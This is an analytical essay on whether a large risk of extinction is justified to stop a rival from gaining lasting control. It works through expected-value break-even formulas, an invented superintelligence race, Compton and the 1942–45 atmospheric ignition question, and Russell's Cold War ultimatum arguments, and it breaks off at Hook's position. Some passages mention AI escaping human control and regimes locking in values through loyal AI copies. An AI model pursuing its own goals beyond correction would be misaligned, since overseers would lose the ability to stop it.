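# Is it justifiable to accept a large risk of extinction to prevent a rival value system gaining control?

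## The choice and how to calculate it

Some people have argued that a serious risk of ending humanity is worth taking if the alternative is lasting rule by a rival value system, while others have refused that risk. The rival was Nazi Germany in the Second World War and world communism in the Cold War. In the 2020s it is an authoritarian state armed with superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans in nearly all cognitive tasks. In 1942 the feared cause of extinction was a bomb that might ignite the atmosphere. Later it was nuclear war, and now it is often AI that its makers cannot control. In each case, the people making the argument have had to say how large a chance of extinction, if any, would be justified to stop the rival.

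Suppose a democratic government must decide whether to rush to build superintelligence before an authoritarian rival, which will have it in about two years. The government's own laboratories could finish first if they dropped most of their safety testing, but its advisers estimate a 20% chance that the hurried system would kill everyone. If the government holds back, the advisers expect the rival to finish first with a slower and more careful programme. They estimate a 5% chance that the rival's system would kill everyone. Otherwise, humanity would survive under the rival's permanent rule.

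Real governments do not have such precise odds, but people are already debating a similar choice. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe a narrative that has taken hold in the United States, in which the country is already racing China to build such systems. They argue against racing because a rival may overtake the racer anyway, the race may set off a war, and it may end in loss of control, where AI systems pursue their own goals and humans can no longer correct or stop them.

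### Control that lasts

The invented case depends heavily on the words "for good". The most useful term here is Bostrom's "singleton". *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) applies it to a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and has effective control over major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

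The term "singleton" is neutral and could describe a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. Bostrom thought a good singleton might be valuable because it could end arms races and solve other problems that many independent powers cannot solve between them. He worried that a bad one would have no societies outside it to limit the harm. When a single country adopts a ruinous system, competitors may overtake it, other states may invade, some of its people may leave, and its reformers can copy better-run societies elsewhere.

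A singleton could arise from a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate everyone else. Bostrom named AI and molecular nanotechnology as fields where a breakthrough might give someone such a lead. A government that beat its rival to superintelligence might itself become a singleton, and the case for hurrying rests on the assumption that it would be a good one. Bostrom also noted that trying to create a singleton by force could be costly and risky, as could trying to prevent one.

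Supremacy today does not guarantee supremacy in a thousand years, so we also need the term lock-in, meaning a state in which nobody can any longer displace one set of values or rulers. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, define it more broadly, as an event after which far fewer outcomes remain at all likely for some important feature of the long-term future that was previously uncertain. Extinction is a lock-in event on their definition. Their main claim is that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen set of values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. By AGI they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human.

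Part of their case rests on why past governments fell. Foreign powers invaded, or set a tempting example. Leaders grew old and died, and their successors thought differently. New technologies favoured new values, and sometimes the army changed sides. A regime with no foreign competitors and a workforce of loyal AI systems would escape most of these pressures. It could store its founding values digitally, with error correction and copies in many places. It could also consult a fresh copy of the original system whenever a later one seemed to have drifted. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes a similar mechanism, in which a regime takes a snapshot of a perfectly loyal model and keeps replacing its AI workforce with new copies of it.

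These claims are about what is feasible, not how likely anyone is to do it. Finnveden and colleagues regard the arguments about storing values and fending off challengers as solid, but they are less certain that a regime could align its AI systems with its values and keep them from drifting. Alignment matters for the invented case because a rival that lost control of its own AI would not lock in its values, and its failure would count among the risks of extinction.

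History offers only limited guidance. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing at Econlib (2005), observed that Hitler's Thousand-Year Reich lasted less than thirteen years, and that the Soviet Union and China both became less brutal after Stalin and Mao died. He asked whether these short lives were inherent in totalitarianism or accidental. According to the summary of his answer in 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, Caplan thinks such regimes ended through military defeat or through trouble over the succession, when new leaders relaxed the system, partly because they had learned how much better non-totalitarian countries were doing. A totalitarian world government would have no such countries to be compared with. Better surveillance or longer-lived leaders could make it even more stable. However, the evidence on succession is thin. Finnveden and colleagues mention an analysis by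 the researcher Anders Sandberg indicating that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if people stopped ageing.

At Econlib (2008), Caplan repeated his estimate of a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge during the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more, though he admitted that the estimate involved guesswork. 80,000 Hours considers the risk much lower. Some of that disagreement may come from wording, since its summary describes Caplan's figure as the risk of "perpetual" totalitarianism, which is a stronger claim than his.

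### Extinction and existential catastrophe

A thousand-year tyranny would be appalling to live through, but if humanity were free for the rest of a million-year future, the tyranny would take up only a thousandth of that future. People who accept a risk of extinction to stop a rival are usually thinking of a tyranny that nobody can end, which would take up the whole future. Their argument is far weaker if the tyranny would be temporary.

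An existential catastrophe is extinction or any other permanent loss of most of what the future could be worth. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) gives as one example an oppressive regime that uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world, so that most future people live in very poor conditions. The philosopher Toby Ord, in a passage quoted by 80,000 Hours, counts a dystopia as "a dark age in our story" rather than an existential catastrophe if it leaves humanity's chances open once it ends.

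Greaves points out that even someone who had just watched a global takeover could not be certain it was permanent. A government deciding years beforehand knows even less, so it can only estimate the probability that the rival's control would last.

Extinction means the end of humanity with no successors. Greaves points out that another kind of being could replace *Homo sapiens* without catastrophe, provided it had the intelligence and sentience that make humans special. People disagree about which AIs would count as successors. In a *Discussion Thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum, the organisers of a debate defined "our extinction" as the extinction of intelligent life originating on Earth. One participant objected that this would exclude an AI takeover that killed every human, so long as the AI survived. An organiser proposed counting such a takeover as extinction if the AI was not conscious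 or had no moral value, but another participant replied that this built a contested moral judgement into the definition. Anyone who quotes a probability of extinction from AI should therefore say which of these outcomes it covers.

### The break-even risk

The usual way to compare two gambles is by expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its chance. To set a scale, let extinction have the value 0 and one's own preferred future the value 1. The rival's future, meaning the long-term future if the rival gains lasting control and humanity survives, then has some relative value r. An r of 0.8 means that the rival's future would be worth four-fifths as much as one's own. A negative r means that it would be worse than extinction.

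*The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, uses very similar arithmetic. It also sets extinction at 0 and multiplies the chance of survival by the expected value of the future given survival. But it sets 1 at the best feasible future, and in one illustration it supposes that humanity can expect only 10% of that value if it survives. This difference in scale doesn't change r, because r is a ratio. If one's own side could expect a future worth 0.10 on Forethought's scale, and the rival's future would be worth 0.08, r is still 0.8. A person can therefore be gloomy about the future in general and still have a clear view of r, so long as their own side's future would be better than extinction.

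Now let p be the chance of extinction if the government acts to stop the rival, and q the chance if it does not. Assume for the moment that acting always works, and that not acting always gives the rival lasting control. The expected value of acting is 1 − p, and the expected value of not acting is (1 − q)r. Acting is better when

p < 1 − (1 − q)r.

The right-hand side is the break-even risk, the chance of extinction at which the two options have equal expected value. In the invented case, r might be 0.8 and q is 5%, so the break-even risk is 1 − 0.95 × 0.8, or 24%. The advisers put p at 20%, so on this test the government should hurry, although the expected values are close (0.80 against 0.76). All the numbers in the calculation are illustrative.

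Such a mild verdict on the rival can justify such a large risk because the loss would be permanent. In expected value, a future that is one-fifth worse forever is as great a loss as a one-in-five chance of having no future at all. The 24% is the total risk, and five percentage points of it would exist even if the government did nothing, so acting could justify 19 points of extra risk.

The result is very different if the tyranny ends. If the thousand-year tyranny from before is worth nothing while it lasts, and every year of a million-year future counts equally, then r is 0.999 and the break-even risk is about 5.1%. The government could accept roughly a tenth of a percentage point of additional risk to prevent that tyranny.

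### Two doubts

The simple formula favors acting, because it assumes that the rival is certain to take over otherwise and that action is certain to stop it. To replace these assumptions with probabilities, let l be the chance that the rival gains lasting control if the government does not act, and w the chance that acting keeps the rival from control, both given that humanity survives. Rendall and colleagues give a reason to keep w below 1 in the case of AI: at most one party can win the race, and nothing guarantees that it will be the United States.

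If the government does not act and humanity survives, the future is now worth 1 − l(1 − r) on average. If it acts and humanity survives, the future is worth 1 − (1 − w)(1 − r). Multiplying each by the matching chance of survival and setting the two results equal gives a new break-even risk:

1 − (1 − q)[1 − l(1 − r)] / [1 − (1 − w)(1 − r)].

If r stays at 0.8 and q at 5%, while l is 0.5 and w is 0.8, survival is worth 0.9 on average without action and 0.96 after action. The break-even risk is 1 − (0.95 × 0.9) / 0.96, or about 11%. The government's 20% risk, which passed the simple test, is now well above break-even. The extra risk that acting could justify has dropped from 19 percentage points to about 6. Most of the change comes from doubt about whether the rival would take over at all, since setting l to 0.5 and w to 1 already lowers the break-even risk to 14.5%.

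The result depends heavily on r, as the following illustrative figures show. All of them assume that q is 5%.

| Relative value of the rival's future (r) | Break-even risk with no doubts (l = 1, w = 1) | Break-even risk with both doubts (l = 0.5, w = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | about 10% | about 6% |
| 0.8 | 24% | about 11% |
| 0.5 | 52.5% | about 21% |
| 0 | any risk short of certainty | about 41% |
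| −1 | any risk, even certainty | any risk short of certainty |

At r = 0 the rival's future is worth the same as extinction, and the two doubts still bring the break-even risk down to about 41%. At r = −1 the rival's future is as bad as one's own is good. With l at 0.5, the good and bad prospects of holding back then cancel out, so survival is worth nothing on average without action and 0.6 after it. Acting is therefore better than holding back at any risk short of certain extinction. (If r fell below −4, with w still at 0.8, even survival after action would be worth less than extinction on average, and the formula would no longer apply.) Whether any actual rival's future would be worse than extinction is a separate, difficult question, but someone who believes it would be can use this arithmetic to justify almost any risk.

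Acting must also affect who ends up in control. If the rival is just as likely to gain control whether or not the government acts, the break-even risk equals q, and no extra risk is justified. Very little is justified if l is small. If l were Caplan's 5% and r were 0.8, the break-even risk would be just under 6% even for an action that was certain to succeed, less than one percentage point above the risk of doing nothing. Caplan's figure covers every possible world totalitarian government over a thousand years, however, and l might be higher for a particular rival on the verge of superintelligence.

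The formula still simplifies by giving the full value of 1 to any surviving world that the rival does not control, even one that has just come through a terrible war, and by treating the rival's conduct as fixed. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues drop the second assumption in their preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026). In their model, two states each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause, and each ends up with a safe win, a safe loss or a catastrophe that ruins both. They find that pausing serves each state's own interest once the harm from a catastrophe is large enough relative to the other variables. Under some conditions, however, both states would prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race, but each fears that the other will race if it pauses. A government's choice may then change what the rival does, and therefore the values of q and l.

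Their scale converts to the one above. If a safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 0 and a catastrophe −4, a safe loss is four-fifths of the way from catastrophe to a safe win, so r is 0.8. But their scale measures a state's self-interest, and a government that cared about the whole human future might choose a different r. Their 15% chance of catastrophe from racing can't be used directly as p either, because it includes outcomes other than extinction, such as the permanent loss of human control. Roussel and colleagues note that median forecasts for extinction alone are often around 5%.

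### What a defender of the risk needs

The argument for accepting a large risk of extinction rests on five premises, and each of them can fail:

1. The rival's future would be much worse than one's own, so that r is low.
2. Without action the rival would be likely to gain control, and its control would last, so that l is high.
3. Acting would prevent this, so that w is high.
4. No safer option exists. The formula compares only two courses of action, and a third might keep the rival out almost as reliably at a much lower risk.
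5. Expected value is the right test for a gamble of this kind, although some philosophers prefer other rules when the worst outcome is this bad.

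## Arthur Compton and the risk of igniting the atmosphere, 1942 to 1945

The earliest case comes from the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. In 1942 about eight physicists were working on the theory of the bomb in Berkeley, California. One of them, Edward Teller, asked what would happen to the air around the explosion. Two nitrogen nuclei can in principle collide and turn into oxygen and carbon, releasing a lot of energy. If that energy set off further collisions, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe, who later led the theoretical division at the Los Alamos laboratory, told this story in a 1991 interview, which *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* (Horgan, 2015) printed in full. Bethe recalled that J. Robert Oppenheimer, who soon became head of Los Alamos, called it "a terrible possibility" and went to tell his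 superior, Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago.

The Americans wanted a bomb largely because they feared a German one. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and in August 1939 Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt that a chain reaction in uranium might make "extremely powerful bombs" possible. According to the US Department of Energy, Einstein believed the German government was supporting this research, and he urged the United States to do the same. *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, an article in Nautilus, describes the same fear as a motive for Compton and Oppenheimer's decision about the atmosphere.

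Compton described his reaction many years later to the novelist Pearl S. Buck, who wrote about their conversation in *The American Weekly* in 1959. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes her article. By her account, Oppenheimer feared that the bomb might explode the hydrogen in the sea as well as the nitrogen in the air. Compton told her it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind".

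Taken literally, this means stopping Hitler would not justify any chance of extinction, however small. But Buck also reported that Compton would tolerate a very small chance, and the project went ahead.

### Energy gained and energy lost

Nuclei carry a positive charge and repel each other, so they fuse only when they collide very fast, which requires a very high temperature. For a reaction to spread through the air, each newly heated region must gain more energy from fusion than it loses. Otherwise the region cools and the reaction dies out. The region loses energy mainly through its electrons, which take up part of the heat and give it off as radiation. Air is so transparent that most of this radiation escapes.

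Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out this comparison in a Los Alamos report, LA-602. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so they deliberately overestimated the danger. In their most pessimistic case, they assumed that every direct collision between two nitrogen nuclei caused a reaction. Even then, they found that losses exceeded gains at every temperature. But the safety factor, the ratio of losses to gains, shrank as the temperature rose. At around 10 million electronvolts, or roughly 100 billion degrees, it was less than three.

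That is a thin margin with the world at stake, but no bomb then under consideration could have heated the air to anywhere near that temperature. Doing so would have taken a bomb of more than 1,000 cubic metres, according to the abstract, which Inside Science reproduces. Even then, the electrons would have lost more energy to light through Compton scattering, the effect for which Arthur Compton had won his Nobel Prize.

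In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Bethe (1946) argued from the temperatures that real bombs produce. A bomb heats the surrounding air or water to about a million degrees, while the centre of an ordinary star is at about 20 million. Even in the sun, hydrogen and carbon react so slowly that using up the carbon would take several million years. Bethe concluded that existing bombs were "safe by enormous margins". This is consistent with the thin margin in LA-602, whose worst case assumes a temperature about 100,000 times higher than Bethe's figure for bombs.

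LA-602 is dated 14 August 1946, thirteen months after the first atomic explosion, the Trinity test of 16 July 1945. Jason Matheny, then director of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has said that physicists did the reassuring calculations only after the test. But Bethe said that he worked on the problem in 1942, found ignition "incredibly unlikely" and quickly convinced Teller, and that Konopinski later studied it much more thoroughly at Los Alamos. On his Nuclear Secrecy Blog, the historian Alex Wellerstein mentions an unpublished 1943 report by Konopinski and Teller, which he knows only from references to it. He thinks the reasoning before Trinity was probably similar to that of LA-602, but he isn't sure it was the same.

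### Three in a million

Buck wrote that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had turned out to be more than "approximately three in one million". The calculated chance, she added, was slightly less, so the work continued. (Horgan gives her figure as one in three million, which would be a limit nine times stricter.)

The physicist H. C. Dudley repeated Buck's number in the *Bulletin* in 1975. Bethe replied there that "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible," and that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. In the 1991 interview, Bethe attributed some of the confusion to Compton, who had seen neither Bethe's calculations nor Konopinski's and was still troubled by the idea of ignition after the war.

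LA-602 gives some support to Bethe's denial, since it calculates a ratio of energy lost to energy gained, not a probability. To turn that ratio into a probability, somebody would have had to judge how likely the physics was to be wrong. It is also a little suspicious that the calculated risk came out just below Compton's limit. On the other hand, Bethe's own language became firmer over the years. After the war, Time reported, he told a Senate committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely", which is weaker than "simply impossible". Physicists may use the two phrases interchangeably, but the difference matters to anyone applying a limit of three in a million.

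Suppose, all the same, that the limit was real and that Compton set it at the break-even risk. If the bomb was certain to stop Germany and holding back carried no risk of extinction, the formula from the first section reduces to l(1 − r), where l is the chance of lasting Nazi control without the bomb and r is the relative value of a Nazi future. Setting this equal to three in a million ties the two numbers together:

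| Chance of lasting Nazi control without the bomb (l) | Relative value of a Nazi future (r) implied by the limit |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.999994 |
| 10% | 0.99997 |
| 1% | 0.9997 |
| 0.1% | 0.997 |
| three in a million | 0 |

If Compton thought that Germany had a serious chance of winning without the American bomb, he must have ranked a Nazi future almost level with a free one, compared with extinction. This need not mean that he thought well of the Nazis, because he may have expected their rule to end. If l is 10% and Nazi rule is worth nothing while it lasts, a limit of three in a million is right for somebody who expects that rule to last for 30 years of a million-year future. The word "slavery" does not show how long he thought it would last.

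The other reading is that he thought a lasting Nazi victory extremely unlikely. If he valued a Nazi future no more highly than extinction, he must have put l at three in a million. This is hard to believe of someone who, in 1942, was helping to build a bomb because Germany might build one first. It would also make his remark about accepting slavery rather strange.

Compton may have meant only that the project should stop unless the danger was negligible, and the number may be his or Buck's way of saying so. He may well have had no calculation in mind, since people often treat a risk of a few in a million as negligible without asking what they would gain by taking it.

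Compton's description of the choice also leaves out the risk that a German bomb would ignite the atmosphere, which it could do if an American one could. Holding back would not have removed the risk if the Germans tested a bomb of their own, so q would not have been zero. If there was an even chance of a German test, restraint would have removed only half of the danger, and the break-even risk would have been about twice l(1 − r). If a German test was certain, the danger of ignition gave the Americans no reason to hold back. Restraint made sense only if the Germans were likely to fail, or to find the same danger and stop.

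### The calculation might be wrong

A calculation that puts the risk at zero is reliable only if its theory is correct and nobody has made a mistake. If there is one chance in a thousand that the theory has a serious flaw, and one chance in a hundred that a flawed theory has missed a real danger, the chance of disaster is ten in a million, more than three times Compton's supposed limit. These numbers are invented, but they show why a very small estimate can depend almost entirely on how much one trusts the argument behind it. *Probing the Improbable*, a 2010 paper by Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, argues that dangers of this kind call for especially robust methods of estimation.

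In *The Doomsday Machine*, Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, describes discussing the risk with David Hawkins, an official historian of the Manhattan Project. According to the passages in Future and Cosmos' *When Scientists Gambled with Mankind's Destruction* (2018), Hawkins told him firmly that, before the bomb was used, theoretical calculations had never confirmed that the chance of ignition was zero. Even if they had, he said, the experimental physicists would have known that the calculations could contain an error or leave something out. The official history, whose first Los Alamos volume Hawkins wrote, makes the stronger claim that "science and common sense" had assured the impossibility of ignition.

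LA-602 also ends less confidently than it begins. On its last page, it says there is a "distant possibility" that the air might burn in some less simple way. It says that even a reaction that stopped within a few hundred metres might do catastrophic damage worldwide through shock and radioactive contamination. Because the argument was complex and the experimental evidence poor, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller called for further work.

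The weight these doubts deserve depends on what kind of mistake was possible. LA-602 exaggerates the danger at every uncertain step, which protects its conclusion against ignorance of how nitrogen behaves, but not against a process that nobody has thought of. Bethe offered two further defences in 1946. He argued that the particles around a bomb have less energy than those physicists normally study in the laboratory, so the theory was not being applied to unfamiliar energies. He also argued that the elements abundant in air and water are abundant in stars, which would have burned them up long ago if they reacted easily at such temperatures. He admitted that the argument from stars was only supplementary, because astronomers worked out the temperatures inside stars from theory too.

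Teller told Enrico Fermi in October 1945 that the Trinity test in July had been riskier than a test of the much larger hydrogen bomb would be, because it had required more extrapolation from known facts. Wellerstein suspects that Teller was playing up the earlier uncertainty to make his confidence about the hydrogen bomb more convincing. Fermi's own view is less clear. Bethe remembered him jokingly offering bets on whether Trinity would ignite the atmosphere, to relieve the tension. According to one of Ellsberg's sources, Fermi said that ignition would take a miracle, and he put the chance of a miracle at about ten percent. That sounds like another joke, and it is weak evidence that Fermi believed there was a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone.

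Later physics has settled the matter in Bethe's favour. Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of the Livermore weapons laboratory concluded in a 1979 study that no explosion could set off a spreading nuclear detonation in the Earth's air or oceans. They found that igniting the oceans would require twenty times their actual concentration of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and a bomb of 20 million megatons. This is better evidence than the Earth's survival after Trinity, since nobody would have been left to observe the other result. But it was not available to Compton, and we should judge his decision by what he could have known.

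### After the German surrender

Inside Science reports that the Germans had mostly given up on a bomb by 1942, largely for logistical reasons, so for most of the project the threat was smaller than the Americans feared. It ended when Germany surrendered in May 1945, about ten weeks before the Trinity test. By the time of the test, l was practically zero, so the break-even risk for stopping the Nazis was also practically zero, and even a risk of three in a million would have been too high.

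The United States was still at war with Japan, and ending that war early would save lives, but this was a very different reason for the test from preventing permanent Nazi rule. The world had about 2.3 billion people in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing them all amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths. A bomb that shortened the war could easily have justified that risk if only the living counted, but the risk would be far harder to justify if the loss of every future generation counted too, since the world would have recovered from a longer war.

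According to CERN Courier, Winston Churchill and James Byrnes, the US secretary of state, also wanted the political advantage that sole possession of the bomb would bring. Compton and Oppenheimer were among the scientists who advised immediate military use, although other project scientists had argued for restraint in the Franck Report. This advice concerned what to do with a working bomb. Neither Buck's account nor Bethe's mentions anyone asking again, after Germany surrendered, whether to accept any risk of extinction in order to have one.

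Oppenheimer gave a reason for making the bomb that had little to do with any enemy. In a remark quoted in Word and Silence's *Week of the Bomb* (2019), he said that when something is "technically sweet", people go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only after it has worked. He did not think anybody had opposed making the bomb.

The physicists' estimate of the danger had also fallen. Bethe said that by July 1945 he was completely certain the air would not ignite, and worried only about whether a component he had helped to design would work. Anyone who shared his certainty had no atmospheric risk to reconsider. The end of the German threat mattered to people who still thought there was some risk, and Compton, by Bethe's account, was one of them.

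### Who knew and who decided

The question seems to have stayed largely among the project's scientists and administrators. Teller raised it, Oppenheimer took it to Compton, and Compton, if Buck is right, set the limit. James Conant, the president of Harvard and a senior administrator of the project, had also heard of it. When the flash at Trinity lasted longer than he expected, he first thought the atmosphere had caught fire, a possibility people around him had joked about a few minutes earlier.

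According to Future and Cosmos, there is no record of the scientists telling a US president about the risk. The lack of a record doesn't prove that nobody did, and a physicist who agreed with Bethe would have had no danger to report. Still, if Compton did accept a three-in-a-million risk, he seems to have accepted it for the whole world without referring the decision to any elected official.

Hitler had heard about a similar danger. Albert Speer, his armaments minister, recalled that the physicist Werner Heisenberg would not say for certain whether a chain reaction could be kept under control, and that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" at the thought of the Earth turning into a glowing star under his rule. Logistical problems better explain Germany's decision not to build the bomb, although some people have since credited Hitler with refusing it because of this danger.

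The physicist Percy Bridgman objected in 1946 to the US Navy's plan to set off an atomic bomb under water. He admitted he knew little nuclear physics, but he found the argument for running "even the slightest risk of such a colossal catastrophe" very weak. According to Wellerstein, Bridgman was more worried that the public would turn against science if it learned that scientists had been careless with such a risk. His objection reached General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project. Wellerstein could not tell whether it changed anything, but he wonders whether it prompted Konopinski, Marvin and Teller to write up LA-602.

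## Bertrand Russell and Sidney Hook on war or communist rule, 1945 to 1962

The British philosopher Bertrand Russell began writing about the danger of atomic war within weeks of Hiroshima. He had opposed the First World War and supported the Second. David Blitz writes in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?* that Russell now saw the Soviet Union as the successor to Nazi Germany, an expanding totalitarian power. Only the United States had the bomb, and between 1945 and 1948 Russell repeatedly urged the West to use this brief advantage to demand that the Soviet Union accept international control of weapons, and to threaten war if it refused. Ten years later he held that communist rule of the whole world would be better than a nuclear war, and the American philosopher Sidney Hook attacked him for it.

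The two positions look like opposites, but much of the difference comes from what had happened to the weapons in between.

### A small war now or a large one later

Russell believed that countries with their own armies would sooner or later fight each other, and that a war with atomic bombs on both sides would be ruinous. He thought the only lasting remedy was a world government with a monopoly of the most powerful weapons. In Bostrom's later term, this would be a limited singleton. The Soviet Union would have lost the right to arm itself and make war, but it could have kept socialism at home, as Perkins points out in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War* (1994). The Soviet government refused any such arrangement and rejected the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control.

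The American monopoly on atomic bombs could be used to overcome this refusal, but only for a few years. In an October 1947 lecture in Amsterdam, reported under the headline *Western Europe Faces Grim Destruction if War Comes*, Russell predicted that the Soviet Union would make new demands once it had a store of bombs, and that a war by then would leave Western Europe as little more than a site for military outposts. He argued elsewhere that year that if the West forced a decision at once, the Soviet government would very probably give way. If it did not, "the war might be so short as not to involve utter ruin".

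In terms of the break-even formula, Russell claimed that p, the chance of extinction if the West acted, was lower than q, the chance if it held back. If that is right, and if acting also makes communist control of the world no more likely, then acting has the higher expected value for any r from 0 to 1, however bad communist rule would be. Russell expected his threat to reduce the danger of both extinction and tyranny, whereas in Compton's problem building the bomb created the danger. But Russell's threat risked a war that might kill millions of people, and the formula does not count those deaths.

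Still, Russell was accepting some risk of complete ruin. In December 1947 he told the Royal Empire Society in London that the Soviet Union would probably submit to an ultimatum. He claimed only that, if it did not, "the world might survive the resulting war", provided that the West acted soon.

The argument also depends on a large war being very likely if the West waits, and Russell thought it was. Blitz describes a 1948 article, *The Outlook for Mankind*, in which Russell listed six possible futures and ranked the four he thought worth considering. His first choice was an agreement to divide the world into two zones that left each other alone. His second was an early war ending in American victory, then came a Soviet victory, and last an inconclusive war, with each side preparing for the next one. He judged a lasting division of the world unlikely and a Soviet return to capitalism highly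 improbable, but the division lasted and the return to capitalism followed, without a large war.

Others at the time proposed safer options. Albert Einstein, who also wanted a world government, proposed inviting the Soviet Union to join and, if it refused, going ahead without it while leaving it free to join later. The American diplomat George Kennan proposed "containment", a patient and firm resistance to Soviet expansion. He warned that threats could make yielding too damaging for the Soviet government, even if it saw that yielding was sensible. Blitz thinks Russell's case is weaker because he never answered Kennan. Russell had also described a safer option. In October 1945 he suggested that, if world government proved out of reach, the United States might keep its atomic monopoly for the time being and protect any country that joined it and gave up making bombs. He called this "less desirable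 and less effective". It was a fair forecast of NATO, made, as Perkins notes, four years before the alliance was founded.

The US government considered and rejected preventive war, meaning war begun to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. NSC-68, a central 1950 policy paper that Blitz quotes, said that responsibility for a surprise attack would be "morally corrosive" to Americans. It also said that military victory would probably not bring the United States much closer to winning the ideological conflict or make a satisfactory international order possible. These doubts about victory are a reason to set w, the chance that acting keeps the rival from lasting control, lower than Russell did.

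### What Russell advocated

Scholars mostly agree about what Russell wrote in these years but disagree about what to call it and how much to blame him. Perkins thinks the answer depends on what Russell expected to happen. He distinguishes between calling for an attack, calling for an ultimatum in the belief that the other side will accept it, and calling for an ultimatum in the belief that it will lead to war. He finds that from 1945 to 1947 Russell publicly supported an ultimatum that he expected to succeed. In a private letter of September 1945, Russell described an American war for world empire as the one thing that could save the world, but also as "a thing which I should not dream of advocating".

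Russell's confidence that the threat would work faded in 1948. In March, after communists had seized power in Czechoslovakia, he still favoured making it but gave "no opinion" on whether it would succeed. In May he wrote to Walter Marseille, an American correspondent, that "Communism must be wiped out", and added, "I do not think the Russians will yield without war." Perkins calls this letter harsh and perhaps indefensible, and says he knows of no other statement, public or private, in which Russell went so far.

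The best-known episode came in November 1948, when Russell spoke at Westminster School in London. Asked about Britain's chances in another war, he replied that if the Soviet Union continued its aggressive policy, there were three possibilities: a war before it had the bomb, which the West would win quickly; a war afterwards, which the West would win after "frightful carnage"; or submission, which he dismissed as unthinkable. Nigel Lawson, a pupil at the school and later Britain's chancellor of the exchequer, remembered this as a plain call for a nuclear attack. Blitz answers that Lawson had forgotten both the opening condition and the main talk, in which Russell hoped that a stronger Western alliance would convince the Soviet government that it could not win a war.

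Blitz therefore says that Russell proposed a "conditional threat of war" and never publicly advocated preventive war. He contrasts Russell with the mathematician John von Neumann, who reportedly said that if others wanted to bomb the Soviet Union tomorrow, he would ask why not today. Under Russell's policy the Soviet government could avoid war by meeting its conditions, whereas nothing it could do would have satisfied von Neumann. Perkins later wrote that he essentially agreed with Blitz and did not much care what the policy was called.

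Another philosopher, Douglas Lackey (1996), thinks the condition excuses very little. In *Reply to Perkins on "Conditional Preventive War"*, he imagines a serial killer who has resolved to murder the next girl he meets in a pink polka-dot dress. The resolution is just as wicked if the killer thinks he is unlikely to meet one. Lackey adds that the actual probability of war is what counts for a utilitarian, and Russell had very little information about how the Soviet government would react. Stalin would have believed the threat only if President Truman had committed himself to it publicly and irrevocably. Lackey concludes that Russell was recommending either ineffective bluffs or "murderous commitments".

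The killer's resolution, however, does nobody any good, whereas Russell intended his threat to prevent a war. Blitz cites the philosopher R. M. Hare, who argued that making a threat can have the best consequences even where carrying it out would not. This later became a central problem in the ethics of nuclear deterrence. But Lackey is right about the evidence, because the case for an ultimatum depended on a guess about Stalin, and within three years Russell himself had lost confidence in it.

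In November 1950 the Cambridge University Labour Club, of which Russell was honorary president, condemned his recent remarks on preventive war by 28 votes to 8, according to Bone's *Two Letters Preventive War 1950–51*. In 1953 Russell called the story that he had supported a preventive atomic war "a Communist invention". The next year Marseille published the letter of May 1948. When the BBC asked Russell in 1959 whether he had advocated preventive war, he replied, "It's entirely true, and I don't repent of it." He said he had denied it earlier because he had forgotten.

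Perkins does not quite believe Russell. As recently as 1951, Russell had admitted in print that he once hoped to move the Soviet government by threats. Perkins suspects that Russell had forgotten only the letter to Marseille, and that he later described it as milder than it was because it could make people doubt that his public optimism was sincere. If so, at least once in 1948 Russell supported an ultimatum that he expected to bring war.

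### After the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, which ended the opportunity that Russell had wanted the West to take. In 1950 he still preferred war to "the extension of the Kremlin's power over the whole world". The Spectator (1996) dates his change of mind to the Soviet hydrogen bomb, and Blitz also thinks that hydrogen bombs on both sides changed his strategy. In February 1958, Time magazine reported that Russell and the writer Philip Toynbee expected nuclear disarmament to lead to communist domination, and preferred that to the prospect of nuclear war.

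Russell's values had changed less than this suggests. In 1948 he had already ranked a Soviet victory above an inconclusive war, apparently because a world under one government, even a dreadful one, would stop preparing for the next war. By 1958 the West could no longer win a war with limited losses. He did reverse himself on one point. He had told the audience at Westminster School that submission was unthinkable, but he was now willing to consider it, though it was never his first choice. Blitz stresses that Russell was campaigning for disarmament and the abolition of war in the late 1950s, and that critics who ignored this made him look like an advocate of surrender.

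### Hook's case for accepting the risk

Hook set out his position in *A Foreign Policy for Survival*, which appeared in the American magazine The New Leader in April 1958, according to the Russell Archives' catalogue. The magazine sent Russell a copy within days, and the two men debated in its pages that year. Hook discussed the issue again in *The Cold War and the West* (1962), a symposium of fifteen writers in the journal Partisan Review.

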